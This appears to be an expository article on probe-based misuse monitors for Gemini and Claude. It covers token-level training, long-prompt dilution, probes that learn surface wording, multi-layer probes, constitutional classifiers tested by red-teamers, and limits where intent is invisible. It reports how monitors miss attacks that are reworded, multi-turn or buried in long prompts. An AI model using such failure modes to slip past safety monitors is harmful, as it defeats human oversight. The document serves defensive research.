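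A probe can be trained to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful later. The hidden states for the shared opening are identical, so ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm there. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this by weighting each token's training error by e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore penalised very little for rating the harmless opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm. *BarrierSteer*, by contrast, labels every token of a harmful answer as unsafe, including any harmless opening.

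### Prompts a hundred times longer than the training data

Google DeepMind uses probes to monitor Gemini for misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying experiments on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of program code.

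Averaging a probe's token scores fails when a short harmful request is part of a very long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens with a score of 5 each, followed by 900,000 tokens of harmless code with a score of −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, and the request passes. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but then a single harmless token that scores high by chance is enough to flag a prompt. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe flags about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens.

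The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests lies between these extremes. It uses learned weights to average over every stretch of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. An attention probe averages over the whole prompt but learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The table compares the selected probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the prompt and an instruction to classify it.

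| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 10% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 10% | 0% | 82% | 6% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 7% |
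| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |

The two attention probes have the same design and differ only in their training data. The second caught long attacks that the first missed, so the hidden states must have contained signs of those attacks that the first probe failed to detect. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a design that would work without it.

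Changes other than length also led to missed harmful requests. When a language model had reworded the requests, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. In conversations that began harmlessly and turned harmful over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

These miss rates partly reflect the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose to minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They also deliberately tested on data that differed from the data used to set the thresholds, so a conformal bound, which requires exchangeable data, would not have been guaranteed to hold. The best combination, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty is large.

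### Harmful meaning or familiar wording

A probe can score well on test data without detecting harm if harmful and harmless prompts differ in style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for this by training probes on three families of open language models, using the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each prompt. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but on two other collections of harmful prompts, they classified between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful.

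A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets, with accuracy mostly above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each harmful prompt by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it reword the harmless versions in a different style. The table shows the results for AdvBench, one of the collections of harmful prompts.

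| Language model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless twins flagged | Reworded twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99% | 76% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 74% | 0.2% |

The probes had mainly learned the form of the request. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

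Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because three types of classifier all failed in the same way. This goes further than the evidence, since all three learned from the same data, which included no harmless twins and in which word counts alone almost separate the two classes. The experiment shows what probes learn from such data, but not what the hidden states contain. When asked directly, the language models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly, which suggests that they represent the difference somewhere. The reported test did not include the harmless twins, so it is unclear how well the models would have done on those.

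Better training data seem to help. The probes for Gemini were trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, which security experts collected and labelled. The selected probe flagged only 7% of new questions of this kind. The models and topics differ, so this does not directly test the same claim.

### Several layers and whole conversations

The choice of layer may matter too. Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers separately, and detected fewer than half of the unfamiliar harmful prompts with each. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave one probe the hidden states of all layers. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. Harmful prompts may therefore be easier to detect from several layers together than from one.

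Reading the whole conversation can reveal that an answer which looks harmless by itself is harmful as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's older system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. In a later version of that design, testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts. With a single classifier that read the prompt and answer together, they found 2 in 226,000. A failure counted as serious if one jailbreak obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions about weapons.

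The newest system uses a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to monitor every conversation. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. The first system had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but the later version of the old design flagged only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the probe. The larger improvement is in computation, since the new system adds only 3.5% as much as the old design did.

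Neither flag rate measures how many harmful conversations got through. The evidence on that comes from testers, who spent about 1,700 hours on the new system and found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's failure rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or fewer about 12% of the time. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the new system fails less often. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

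### The same request from different people

In all the failures described so far, the text contained the distinguishing information, so a better probe, more layers or a longer excerpt could in principle reveal it. The text lacks that information when two people send the same request for different purposes. For example, a developer may ask for a list of a program's security flaws to fix them, and an attacker may ask for the same list to break in. The two requests produce the same hidden states in every layer, so neither a probe nor a classifier that reads the text can tell them apart.

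Test results do not measure this problem. In the data for the Gemini probes, security experts labelled requests to review code for vulnerabilities as harmless, which is reasonable for most people who send them. But each text has only one label regardless of who sends it, so a probe that matched every label would have an error rate of zero and still let through a request from an attacker who sent one of the texts labelled harmless.

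Further conversation helps if it reveals what the person wants. An honest user can explain that the program is their own, but an attacker can write the same sentence, which makes the two conversations identical again.

Information from outside the conversation can separate honest requests from harmful ones with the same wording. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level measures as a complement to probes. Suppose 60% of the honest users who send a certain request, and 2% of the harmful ones, have accounts with a verified security firm. A system that answers only these accounts refuses 40% of the honest requests and misses 2% of the harmful ones. These error rates add up to 42%, whereas they always add up to 100% for a system that sees only the text, because it can't tell the requests apart. The benefit lasts only as long as verified accounts are hard to obtain. If 30% of harmful requests came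 from such accounts because attackers had learned to acquire them, the miss rate would rise from 2% to 30%, and the system would still refuse 40% of the honest requests.
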